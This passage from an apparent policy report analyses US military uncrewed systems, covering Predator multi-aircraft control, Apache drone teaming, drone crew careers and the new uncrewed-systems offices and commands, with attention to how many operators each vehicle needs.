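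In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, experimented with robots converted from old M113 troop carriers, which they controlled from modified Bradley fighting vehicles. Each robot had a remote driver and a gunner. A larger experiment at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022 used purpose-built prototypes. The Army hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one soldier control several robots. That is harder on land than in open sky, because ditches, trees and mud mean a ground robot can't go long without an operator's attention, and an armed robot also needs someone to identify its targets.

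The Army hired four companies in 2023 to build new prototypes. In 2025, after years of research and experiments with soldiers, it cancelled the programme before buying production vehicles. The cancellation was part of a wider shift in Army spending, so it is weak evidence against armed ground robots. Later projects can still use the experiments if the Army keeps the records of what the remote drivers and gunners had to do.

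### What Replicator delivered

Replicator was an attempt to cross the same gap within 18 to 24 months. Hicks announced it in August 2023, with the goal of fielding thousands of relatively cheap drones in that time, mainly to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Defense Innovation Unit led the work.

The Pentagon announced Replicator about a month before a new fiscal year, when it had already submitted that year's budget. Hicks's team therefore looked for systems that the services were already funding, and asked Congress to let it move money between existing budget lines. Senate appropriators had warned that a general power to start programmes outside the normal budget review would undermine Congress's constitutional control of spending. After months of negotiation, Congress included money for Replicator in the 2024 budget. Hicks and Sherman put the total cost at about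 $1 billion over two years.

The available evidence suggests that Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline, not thousands. T.S. Allen, who had directed its first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, said that his team had delivered hundreds before he left in the summer of 2025 and had thousands more on contract. He considered this "mission accomplished", Aviation Today (2025) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also cites one former official as saying that only hundreds had arrived by that summer. The exact number is classified, and the Pentagon would not give DefenseScoop a figure (*DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, 2025), so the public estimate depends heavily on Allen. Hicks and Sherman say that the programme was on track when they left in January 2025 and that it may have reached its goal since.

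Responsible Statecraft, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes several causes of Replicator's delay. Some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in large numbers. Others were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. Hicks and Sherman say the second round of purchases emphasised such software, but the Pentagon was still running its contest for an "orchestrator" in November 2026, more than three years after Replicator began.

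Without that software, a large purchase of drones requires many operators. Flying 1,000 drones at once takes 1,000 pilots on duty if each drone has its own pilot, but 250 if one operator can handle four. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed the number of operators, their training and possible changes to the forces' organisation among the questions still facing Congress. Units had begun training on some of the drones by August 2024, but the two-year goal was stated in drones delivered, so officials had little reason to settle crew numbers first.

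The whole Replicator portfolio then moved from the Defense Innovation Unit to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, according to a Pentagon statement to The Washington Times (2025). Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) says that the Pentagon officially dissolved Replicator, which had lacked a permanent home and consistent funding. Hicks and Sherman emphasise that officials promised to continue the work. Both accounts can be true, since the programme ended but its projects moved to a new owner. At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said the new group would lead on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort, Drone Dominance, concentrated on small ones. The $54 billion sought for the new group is about 54 times Replicator's cost, so the group may have the money that Replicator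 lacked.

### Buying quickly and learning in use

Supporters of faster buying argue that a slow process is also risky, because an enemy can adapt while officials perfect a requirement. Bill Greenwalt, a defence analyst, told Congress in 2023 that the normal acquisition system could meet Replicator's deadlines only in very limited circumstances. In *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here’s what comes next* (2025), he welcomed the end of the joint process. Users also discover things that are not in any requirement. According to the Defense Science Board, arming surveillance drones such as the Predator grew out of wartime experimentation. Some Ukrainian front-line units choose and buy drones themselves, which further shortens the path from user to manufacturer.

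Hicks and Sherman's best example is the mine-resistant truck that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties among troops riding in it were about 75% lower than in Humvees. The Pentagon kept requirements to a minimum, used proven technology, and produced, tested and fielded the trucks at the same time. But the programme had an almost unlimited budget and constant support from senior leaders. Soldiers also had much less to learn than they would with a control station for several drones, because they already knew how to drive a truck.

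One argument against moving quickly is that speed can carry a mistake further. After the Pentagon abolished JCIDS, a service official asked in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" Speed can also weaken oversight. Some members of Congress found it difficult to get information about Replicator even though they were being asked to fund it. The most relevant warning for crew numbers is that the services needed extra staff for the drones they had rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan.

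Learning in use also requires someone to collect the lessons and someone with the right to change the software. The Defense Science Board asked for a single system through which operators in every service could report problems and suggest improvements. If the manufacturer owns the software, those reports may lead to another contract negotiation rather than a change to the software.

Moving quickly is easiest to justify for cheap vehicles that a force expects to lose and replace. It is harder to justify for crew cuts, because a unit that has given up three of its four operators can't get trained replacements in a week. A service could buy the search aircraft quickly for two battalions, keep all four operators in each crew at first, and record how often the extra three have to step in. If they rarely do, even under jamming, the service can write the four-aircraft requirement from its own units'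 results.

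## Two cases compared: Predator multi-aircraft control and Apache teaming with drones

In 2006 the US Air Force began using a control station from which one pilot could fly up to four Predator drones. By 2009 it was again flying each Predator with its own crew. Meanwhile, the US Army was teaching crews of its Apache attack helicopters to work with drones, and it built this practice into its units and manuals. The Army's approach, meant to let helicopter crews see more before they came under fire, proved easier to adopt than the Air Force's effort to use fewer pilots per drone.

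### One pilot and four Predators

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone that could stay in the air for most of a day and carry two Hellfire missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes the first tests of "multi-aircraft control", held over southern Nevada in September 2005. A test unit spent six months preparing training and safety plans, then flew two aircraft at once for two days and four for another two. One pilot controlled all four, and each aircraft had its own sensor operator to work the cameras. The pilot was meant to attack with one Predator while the other three waited nearby.

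The system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first mission over Iraq. Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, reported that in July the squadron was still learning to use it. Its pilots trained on real missions and had progressed from controlling one aircraft to controlling three at once. They expected to reach four by January 2007. An officer in the squadron said the system already allowed more flights per pilot and per control station, which mattered because stations were scarce.

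Multi-aircraft control of Predators didn't last. In May 2009 each crew flew one Predator from one station, according to an Air Force Times article that appeared in SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009). Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* says that the Air Force had one ground station that could control up to four Predators but was "seldom used operationally".

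### How many people it could save

The Air Force still wanted multi-aircraft control to work. The number of Predator and Reaper patrols had grown by 660% between 2004 and 2009, and the service was about 100 drone pilots short. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, said it should move towards multi-aircraft control, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*. The plan, which the service published in 2009, called for an improved form of multi-aircraft control in Predator and Reaper stations by late fiscal year 2010.

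*AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Mathewson, 2009), a briefing by the colonel responsible for the plan, estimated how many pilots multi-aircraft control would save. Keeping 50 Reaper patrols in the air around the clock would take 570 pilots, including 70 to fly aircraft to and from their patrol areas. If one pilot could handle two patrols and an aircraft in transit, 250 pilots would be enough, a saving of 56%. Automating half of the patrols as well would reduce the number to 150. The briefing lists this as a 64% saving, but the reduction from 570 to 150 is 74%.

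Mathewson compared multi-aircraft control with work at container ports. One port used four operators for each crane, and another used one operator for six cranes. The comparison makes multi-aircraft control look easier than it is, because a crane moves boxes between known positions and can stop if something goes wrong. A drone pilot may have to follow a car through a town, and the aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

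McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, estimated in more detail how many pilots the Predator force would need. Their simulation followed aircraft through launch, transit, patrol and recovery. Aircraft on quiet missions could share a pilot, but each aircraft on a busy mission had its own. Compared with one pilot per aircraft, the force needed 45% fewer pilots when each could fly two aircraft, 60% fewer with three and 67% fewer with four. The gains shrink with each added aircraft because even perfect sharing would save only 50%, 67% and 75%. McGrogan and Schneider assumed that pilots could cope with any amount of work.

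The saving in crews is much smaller than the saving in pilots, because every aircraft kept its own sensor operator and its own mission intelligence coordinator, who exchanged information with intelligence staff. Four Predators with separate crews therefore need 12 people on duty. Cutting the four pilots by 67% leaves an average of 1.3 pilots and eight other people:

(12 − 9.3) / 12 = 22%

At two and three aircraft per pilot, the same calculation gives savings of 15% and 20%. Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* counts only the pilot and the sensor operator as the basic crew, which would make the largest saving about a third. But the flight plan projected a drone workforce of nearly 15,000, including about 1,650 pilots. Most of the others would maintain aircraft or process the data they collected. A 67% cut in pilots would reduce this workforce by about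 7%.

These percentages understate the value of multi-aircraft control if pilots are the hardest people to find. But in 2020 *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Air Force was short of sensor operators as well as pilots. The version tested in 2005 would not have helped with the shortage of sensor operators.

### How the work piled up

McGrogan and Schneider also modelled the pilot's workload, using software from the Army Research Laboratory. The software scores how much each task demands of a person's eyes, ears, hands, speech and thought. When tasks overlap, it adds a penalty for the conflict between them. For example, a pilot might be following a moving target when three text messages arrive. The tasks score 33.6 on their own. The pilot can't watch the target and read three messages at once, so the software adds 72.2 for the conflict,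 bringing the total to 105.8.

The researchers also needed a threshold for overload. Predator pilots had said that following moving targets with a single aircraft took them close to their limit, so the researchers simulated 12 hours of this work. The score stayed below about 60 for 90% of the time, so they used 60 as the threshold (Colombi, 2011, *Modeling Pilot Workload for Multi-Aircraft Control of an Unmanned Aircraft System*).

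The table shows how much of a simulated shift the pilot spent above it. In the last column, one aircraft had a busy period of about half an hour.

| Aircraft per pilot | All missions quiet | One aircraft busy for part of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

With four aircraft, the pilot was over the threshold for more than a fifth of the shift even when nothing unusual happened. During the busy half-hour, the score rarely fell below the threshold, and McGrogan and Schneider judged the work unmanageable. Controlling two aircraft looked feasible, although a pilot would sometimes have to postpone tasks or pass them to someone else.

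Handovers also took longer, because pilots brief one another on each aircraft in turn. These briefings filled 20% of a shift with one aircraft but 40% with four. Because they are light work, including them in the averages understates how demanding the flying is. When McGrogan and Schneider removed them from one complicated mission with four aircraft, time over the threshold was 36%.

The model has not been checked against people flying four Predators, and its threshold rests partly on pilots' descriptions of their work. It also assumes that a pilot starts every task as soon as it arrives, when a real pilot would let some wait. The highest score with four aircraft came from the quiet shift, because several routine tasks coincided by chance. The sharp rise beyond two or three aircraft is more believable than any single percentage, and it fits the earlier simulation in which the best number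 of combat drones was between two and four.

Some remedies reduced the saving in pilots. A prototype station relied on sensor operators to steer the aircraft within set limits during quiet periods. McGrogan and Schneider noted that this made the pilot a supervisor of enlisted operators who had no formal pilot training. If one of their aircraft had an emergency, the pilot might know little about its situation. The prototype also had a second desk for an on-call pilot. If every such station kept that pilot on duty, four aircraft would need two pilots, so the station could save at most half of the pilots instead of three quarters.

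Colombi concluded that more automation does not necessarily reduce peak workload, because automation was least successful during emergencies and busy missions.

### Why the Air Force stopped using it

Use may have lapsed for several reasons, but the evidence is too thin to rank them. StrategyPage's *The Revolving Door for Predator Pilots* (2007) says pilots could rarely handle more than two Predators at a time. It gives no source for this claim, though the later workload model is consistent with it.

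The system's purpose had also changed. In 2005 it was meant to concentrate firepower, with four aircraft near one target. By 2009 the main aim was to need fewer pilots by having each one fly separate patrols at once. The aircraft might then be far apart and working for different ground units, any of which could suddenly need the pilot's full attention. By 2011 early plans for multi-aircraft control excluded strikes, the use for which the Air Force had first promoted the system, because a distracted pilot might kill friendly troops or civilians.

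The squadrons also had little time to learn, because they were trying out a new way of working while demand for patrols rose every year. StrategyPage reports that pilots came from crewed aircraft, flew Predators for nearly three years and then went back. If so, many of the people who learned to use the station in 2006 would have left by 2009.

Five years after the system became operational, McGrogan and Schneider wrote that the concept for using multi-aircraft control was "not formally defined". They were studying a newer station, but a concept settled in 2006 would presumably have carried over to it. The Air Force had bought equipment and trained some pilots without deciding which missions one pilot could fly at once, who would take over in an emergency or how much a sensor operator could do.

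### Trying again with the Reaper

Cannady reports that the Predator left service in March 2018. The Air Force kept the larger Reaper. General Atomics, which made both aircraft, showed a new system in August 2019. *General Atomics demonstrates multi-mission control and Metis capabilities* (Host, 2019) describes it as a way for one pilot to control several Reapers in transit or on routine surveillance. A company manager told Host that an earlier multi-aircraft system had not been adopted.

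The new version was less ambitious. If an aircraft had to carry out a strike or a busier surveillance mission, the system would hand it to a separate crew at a normal station, according to a company release on UAS Vision. This limited the shared pilot to the quiet work that was easiest in the 2011 model. But a force then needs reserve crews, and their number depends on how many aircraft become busy at once.

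Suppose a wing flies 12 patrols, each busy a quarter of the time, independently of the others. On average, three are busy at once, and six reserve pilots would be enough to give every busy patrol its own pilot about 99% of the time. Three more pilots could each fly four of the quiet aircraft. The wing would then need nine pilots instead of 12, a saving of 25% rather than the 75% it would get if each pilot always flew four aircraft. In a real battle, the patrols would probably become busy together, and the wing would need more pilots.

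The Air Force's special operations command, AFSOC, began trying the idea again in December 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which crews at normal stations launched and landed three Reapers. In between, one crew flew all three for about 30 minutes, moved the areas where they were circling, and carried out a climb and a descent. One crew per aircraft was still the rule in early 2024, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024). AFSOC planned to move in stages to a crew flying several Reapers, then drones of different types, and then formations controlled from mobile sites.

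In an official photograph caption, AFSOC (2023) called a flight on 6 December 2023 "the first attempt" to operate several remote aircraft from one point of control. The Air Force had flown four Predators that way 18 years earlier. AFSOC may have meant its own first attempt, or the first with this equipment. Or the earlier work may have been forgotten, which is plausible when a system falls out of use without a settled concept for its use.

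### What Apache crews do with a drone

An Apache carries a pilot and a copilot-gunner, who handles most of the sensors and weapons. If the gunner can see a drone's video, the crew can find a target before the helicopter comes over a ridge. The drone can also mark the target with a laser while the Apache fires from behind cover. The Army calls this manned-unmanned teaming.

The Army developed Apache teaming with drones gradually. In the 1990s its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme tested software that helped an Apache crew sort information and plan. In the early 2000s the AMUST-D programme combined similar software with a link to the Hunter drone. By the end of that decade some Apaches in service could receive video directly from drones. The next model, the AH-64E, also let the gunner control a drone's camera and route. The first battalion equipped with the AH-64E went to Afghanistan in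 2014.

NATO describes these steps as five levels of interoperability, in a standard for drone control stations called STANAG 4586.

| Level | What the receiving crew can do | Example in an Apache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data through someone else | A headquarters passes on an image of a truck |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone | The gunner watches the truck live |
| 3 | Control the camera or other payload | The gunner turns the camera towards a nearby barn |
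| 4 | Control the drone's flight, but not launch or recovery | The gunner sends the drone to look behind the barn |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery | The crew would also have to land the drone |

The AH-64E can work at up to level 4. These levels describe who has access to the drone, whereas Sheridan's levels of automation describe how much it does by itself. A gunner working at level 4 might only have to pick a point on a map, or might have to steer the drone constantly. The levels also do not measure how many drones one person can handle.

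A higher level isn't always better for the crew. Suppose it takes the gunner 20 seconds to turn the drone's camera to the barn. An Apache flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers about 1.1 kilometres in that time, and only the pilot is looking out. If the gunner asks the drone's operator to move the camera, both people in the helicopter can keep watching the ground. Level 2 and a good radio may be more useful in a fight than level 4, as long as the operator understands what the gunner needs.

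Workload was still a concern after the AH-64E entered service. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018), the Army researcher Grant Taylor said that gunners already managed their own helicopter's weapons, sensors and navigation, and could also receive video from a single drone. He was studying how to simplify this work and how many drones a crew could handle, with the aim of giving crews more capability without distracting gunners from their main job. His account does not include workload scores or show how often crews used the link, so it is weaker evidence about the cockpit than the Predator model is about the control station.

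### Putting Apaches and drones in one unit

The Army decided in the mid-2010s to retire the Kiowa Warrior, a small scout helicopter, and needed something else to find targets for its Apaches. It gave the job to new squadrons that combined 24 Apaches with 12 Shadows, small drones launched from a catapult. The first squadron formed at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 2015.

One commander now had both the Apaches and the Shadow drones. This especially helped training, because the Army taught Apache pilots in Alabama and Shadow operators in Arizona. The squadron could put them in the same exercises and let them discuss afterwards which requests had been unclear. It could also send a Shadow ahead of its Apaches without asking a higher headquarters for one.

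The Air Force described the Predator as an asset of the joint air commander for the whole theatre when it was not on its main task of armed reconnaissance. According to a 2016 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, most Army drones belonged to brigades and divisions and had enlisted operators, whereas Air Force officers flew drones that mainly served the theatre. A Predator squadron could not decide on its own to put its patrols close together or keep them quiet so that one pilot could manage them.

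The Army also changed its manuals. It published a field manual on drone operations in 2009. The 2015 edition of its main aviation manual, FM 3-04, included manned-unmanned teaming among the ways aviation units scout, protect other forces and attack. A new Apache pilot could therefore learn about teaming as part of the job, without taking part in the experiments.

The arrangement lasted about a decade. In February 2024 the Army announced that it would retire the Shadow, which left the squadrons without drones of their own. Apaches could still work with the Gray Eagle, a larger drone related to the Predator, but it belonged to separate units. In 2025 the Army said it would stop buying Gray Eagles and remove an air cavalry squadron, the kind of unit that had combined Apaches and Shadows, from each active combat aviation brigade. The Army can keep the radio links and manuals despite these cuts,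 but regular practice between pilots and drone operators who know one another will be harder to maintain.

### Why one idea lasted longer

| | Predator multi-aircraft control | Apache teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fly up to four drones | Use a drone to help the helicopter |
| Crew | Fewer pilots, but a sensor operator for each drone | The helicopter's crew and the drone's crew both stay |
| Training | Squadron learned on combat missions | Squadrons could train both crews together |
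| Ownership | Theatre commander assigns the patrols | One squadron owned both aircraft from 2015 |
| Doctrine | No formal concept by 2011 | In the main aviation manual by 2015 |

The two cases probably differ most in what happened when operators became too busy. An Apache gunner under fire can stop looking at the drone's video, and the drone's own crew will keep flying it. A Predator pilot who was busy with one aircraft still had three others to look after. The Air Force could make that safe by keeping more pilots on duty, but this would use up the saving that had justified the system.

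For the same reason, the Apache case is poor evidence that one person can supervise many vehicles. Teaming added a drone to the gunner's job without removing anyone from the drone's crew. The case does show that a service can bring a new way for people and machines to work together into its units and manuals, at least when it needs to replace an aircraft it is retiring.

Two cases are too few to show which of the differences in the table mattered most, because the services, aircraft, missions and years all differed. A Predator squadron with its own patrols and a good manual might still have failed because four aircraft were too many. Apache crews might have used drones just as well without owning any. The fact that manuals include teaming does not prove that it made crews more effective in combat.

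A comparison within one service would be more informative. AFSOC could give the multi-aircraft station to one of two similar Reaper squadrons and assign both the same mix of missions for six months. It would need to count everyone on duty, including reserve pilots, and record how often a busy aircraft had to wait for a crew.

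## Units, careers and commands for uncrewed systems

Most of the Predator pilots who learned to fly several aircraft at once in 2006 had probably returned to crewed aircraft by 2009, taking their experience with them. A service can keep that experience by giving operators a permanent unit and a career in uncrewed systems. Otherwise the best operators have good reason to leave, because time spent on a new system does little for their chances of promotion.

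### Promotion and new ways of fighting

Stephen Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that armed forces change in peacetime when respected senior officers work out a new way of fighting and then create a route to promotion for younger officers who practise it. The change can take a generation, because it is secure only when those officers are senior enough to decide what the service buys and how it fights.

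One of Rosen's main cases is the US Navy's adoption of aircraft carriers. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had commanded a battleship, took charge of the Navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. A 1926 law reserved carrier commands for officers qualified in aviation, so an ambitious officer could choose flying and still hope to command a major ship. Older officers could qualify too, and Ernest King, who led the Navy in the Second World War, became a pilot at 48. In Britain, the Royal Air Force controlled most naval flying between the wars, and the Royal Navy had few senior officers who knew aviation well.

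Barry Posen gave civilians a larger role in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that armed forces seldom change much by themselves, and that political leaders who fear a threat make them change, often with help from dissenting officers. The two theories can be combined, because a defence secretary can create an office in a day but it takes many years to produce the experienced colonels to staff it.

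Supervisory control creates a career problem for supervisors. Suppose a sergeant supervises four search aircraft that used to need four operators. If promotion boards reward sergeants for leading people, this sergeant has a weaker record than one who leads the old four-person crew. Improving the system makes the problem worse, because its supervisor then leads even fewer people. A service that wants good supervisors would have to tell its promotion boards to give credit for the job even though it involves leading fewer people.

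### Service identity and beliefs

Rosen's theory explains how officers spread a new way of fighting, but it explains less about why a service prefers some uncrewed vehicles to others. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that technology and military need shaped the American arsenal, but so did beliefs promoted by influential people. These included the idea that new technology would transform warfare and the hope that machines would keep troops out of danger. Each service then favoured systems that fitted its self-image.

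The Army and the Air Force flew closely related aircraft, but the Army's enlisted operators had a Gray Eagle that could take off and land automatically, while Air Force officers for years landed the Predator by hand. Part of the reason may well be that the Air Force was led by pilots, who saw flying as an officer's job and were slow to automate it. The Army also designed the Gray Eagle later, when automatic landing was more mature, and the two services gave their aircraft different missions.

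Beliefs outside the drone force also matter. Macdonald and Schneider surveyed US personnel who direct airstrikes from the ground for an earlier study, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft when friendly troops were in danger. Drone operators may therefore find that the units most in need of help would rather have a crewed aircraft, whatever the drone can do.

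### What Reaper crews learned on the job

Timothy Cullen, an Air Force officer and pilot, observed and interviewed Reaper crews for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The MQ-9 Reaper Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2011). The thesis is an ethnography, a study that tries to describe a group's work by closely observing its members.

As well as flying the aircraft and pointing its camera, Cullen's crews had to build a shared picture of events on the ground. The pilot, sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator pieced it together from video, maps, radio calls and text messages. They adapted their workstations and routines when the original design did not suit the mission. Much of the skill lay in knowing whom to ask, which source to believe and when a colleague had noticed something important.

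This helps explain why the work is hard to hand over. A newcomer can learn the controls from a manual, but learns the habits of a good crew by practising with other people. Counting pilots is also a poor way to measure labour, because a pilot who takes on three more Reapers joins three more working groups, each with its own conversation.

Cullen's thesis describes the Reaper force when it was young and growing quickly, and an ethnography cannot show how common a habit is across the whole force. But it can show planners which tasks to look for before they remove a crew member, and staffing tables often leave those tasks out.

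### Careers in the drone force

The Air Force first staffed its drones largely with pilots borrowed from crewed aircraft. GAO reported in 2014 that drone pilots had done worse than the average for comparable officers on 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006. Busy crews had less time for the courses that help officers win promotion. Drone work may not have caused all of the gap, though, because commanders had sometimes sent their less competitive officers to fly drones.

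In 2010 the service created a separate career field for drone pilots, who could join it without first flying crewed aircraft in an operational squadron. In 2019 GAO found that drone pilots had been promoted at broadly similar rates to other pilots since 2013. That fits Rosen's argument, though better selection may explain some of the improvement.

Better promotion rates did not fill the squadrons. In 2015 Air Force leaders said they needed to train 300 drone pilots a year but were training about 180 and losing about 240. As demand kept rising, the service raised monthly incentive pay for some drone pilots from $650 to $1,500 and later offered retention bonuses of up to $35,000 a year. It was still short of crews in 2020.

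Exhaustion was one reason people left. A survey by the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine, made public in 2011, found high operational stress in 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots. The pilots mainly blamed long hours and frequent shift changes. Trauma from watching strikes affected a smaller group. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) found that 4.3% of 1,084 drone operators reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) found similar rates of mental health diagnoses in the medical records of drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Airmen may hide symptoms to protect their careers, so both studies could understate the problem.

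From these figures, staffing appears to deserve as much attention as the experience of combat. Too few pilots meant longer hours, which encouraged more pilots to leave. Multi-aircraft control was supposed to break this cycle, but a pilot who flies four busy aircraft for as many hours may end the shift more tired than before.

Status was a separate problem. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people who affected combat from a distance, including drone crews. It ranked above the Bronze Star, which the services award for merit or heroism in a combat zone. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected, and the Pentagon cancelled the medal two months later. Schneider and Macdonald's argument about identity explains the dispute better than promotion rates do, because it was about whose work counted as combat.

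The new career field has existed since 2010, and an officer usually needs more than 20 years to become a general. Few officers who started in drones will reach that rank before the 2030s, so it is too early to judge Rosen's theory on this case. The career path could also preserve the wrong practice. Most of these officers learned their work with one pilot for each drone, and even if they know the aircraft better than anyone, they may see little reason to change that ratio.

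### An experimental unit for uncrewed wingmen

A trial unit lets a service find such problems before it commits ordinary squadrons. Its members operate early versions of a system, test tactics and crew arrangements, and tell the designers and headquarters what needs to change. Unlike a demonstration team, the unit belongs to the service and may stay together for years.

The US Air Force set up its Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from the fighters' pilots. The Air Force raised the unit to the equivalent of a squadron in June 2025, before the first two designs had flown, so members could begin by using simulators to study questions such as how much a fighter pilot should control and what the aircraft should do if it loses contact.

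The unit now handles real aircraft. *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026) includes a photograph of its airmen inspecting a YFQ-44A, Anduril's design, at Creech Air Force Base in July 2026. In June, the Air Force had cleared its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft for production, according to *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026). Harper reports that in October officials were still in the early stages of planning how to maintain the aircraft.

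The order of these events limits what the unit can change. It can still influence tactics, software and training, but changing an access panel or enlarging the ground crew will cost more once production has begun. The advantage is that the first regular squadrons may receive aircraft from people who have already operated them.

The Air Force has also proposed a readiness unit that would keep the production aircraft fit to deploy without flying them every day. In 2025 it named Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred location. The service expected the unit to need far fewer people than a comparable fleet of crewed aircraft. Fighter pilots need regular flights to keep up their skills, but the jets' software does not. The maintainers and the fighter pilots who will direct the jets still need practice, though, and they get little of it while the jets are in storage.

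### The Navy's drone boat squadrons

The Navy formed its first unit for uncrewed surface vessels in San Diego in May 2022. The unit took over experimental ships from research programmes. From August 2023, four of them spent about five months in the western Pacific, where the fleet could see how they worked alongside crewed ships. Some had people aboard part of the time, so the voyage also showed how much human help the ships still needed.

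A second squadron, Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3, followed in May 2024 to operate small boats, including the GARC. Small boats are cheap enough to buy in groups, so the number of operators per boat matters much more. The squadron lets the Navy learn how many operators it needs by working with the same sailors over time. A contractor's crew would take much of that knowledge with it when its contract ended.

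In February 2024 the Navy also created the robotics warfare specialist rating. A rating is an enlisted sailor's occupation, with its own training and advancement. Previously, a sailor skilled with drone boats still competed for advancement in another rating, such as electronics technician, and might go next to a destroyer with no uncrewed vessels. The new rating lets that sailor keep working with uncrewed systems and potentially rise to master chief, the highest enlisted rank. It covers autonomy software and data systems as well as the vehicles, which could help with faults between programs like those that reportedly contributed to the 2025 accidents.

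The Navy first opened the rating to sailors who already had relevant experience. This quickly gave the squadrons qualified people, but too few to staff a large fleet. The rating also does not cover officers, who command the squadrons and generally come from the crewed surface fleet. By Rosen's argument, the Navy will also need senior officers with experience of drone boats.

| Trial unit or career | What it has changed so far | What remains open |
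|---|---|---|
| Air Force experimental unit | Airmen work with the jets before regular squadrons get them | Final crew numbers, upkeep and tactics |
| First Navy squadron | Experimental ships have a home in the fleet and have deployed | How few people the ships need on a long voyage |
| Squadron 3 | Sailors operate small boats as their regular job | How many boats one sailor can supervise on operations |
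| Robotics rating | Enlisted sailors can specialise and advance in the field | Enough recruits, and a matching path for officers |

### The portfolio manager for uncrewed systems

Trial units learn about one kind of vehicle, but several kinds may use the same software and radio links. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a single office to direct most of the Pentagon's work on uncrewed systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) sets out the manager's powers, and Breaking Defense (2026) called the manager a "czar".

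The manager decides when a system is ready for mass production and can direct changes to the services' budgets for uncrewed vehicles. The manager can also set common technical standards and stop a system from reaching units, as far as the law allows. The portfolio includes ground vehicles, smaller aircraft, most vessels, defences against drones, and the autonomy and swarming software that could let one person direct many vehicles.

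The order's aircraft category ends at Group 3, which covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). The Reaper and the uncrewed wingmen are much heavier, so the manager would not direct those programmes unless Hegseth or his deputy added them. The order also excludes current major acquisition programmes and the Navy's medium drone ship, but the manager still coordinates with the excluded programmes on data, communications and interfaces.

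The manager oversees operational tests, the development of tactics and the DOTMLPF-P analysis of what units need besides equipment. This obscure power may be the most useful one for crew numbers. Before approving mass production of the four search aircraft, for example, the manager could ask to see the training plan and proof that one soldier can operate all four under jamming.

The manager cannot direct forces in operations and has limited control over careers. Other organisations lend the office many people and continue to administer them. The manager can contribute formally to their performance evaluations, but officers on loan will still look to their parent service for their next job.

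### What Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to do

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would be a military headquarters, whereas the portfolio manager runs an acquisition office. The United States has 11 combatant commands, according to The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Each directs forces in a region or for a particular function, while the services recruit, train and equip them. The newest, Space Command, dates from 2019.

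The proposal expanded quickly during 2026. On 29 April Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command", Inside Government Contracts reported. Such a headquarters sits within an existing combatant command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed allowing, but not requiring, the Pentagon to create a full command. On 30 September Hegseth announced a full command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in current use.

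According to Vincent, the mission approved by late November is to lead the Pentagon in autonomous warfare by bringing the forces and industry together to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. The command should also help the forces adapt during operations and make fighting more expensive for the enemy than for the United States. The mission includes no target for the number of people per vehicle.

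According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". He has not yet settled the details with Congress, but the phrase suggests the command could buy equipment and prepare forces, powers that most combatant commands lack. One precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress gave its own budget and the power to buy equipment specific to its missions.

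A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the new command. Hegseth put the portfolio manager's office in charge of the project and chose two people to lead both, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). Owen West, a former Marine and director of the Defense Innovation Unit, is chief executive. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and senior chief petty officer, is chief operating officer. The portfolio manager's office already exists, but the command does not yet have a commander.

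### Deadlines, money and the services

A one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, gives Project Agincourt four main deadlines:

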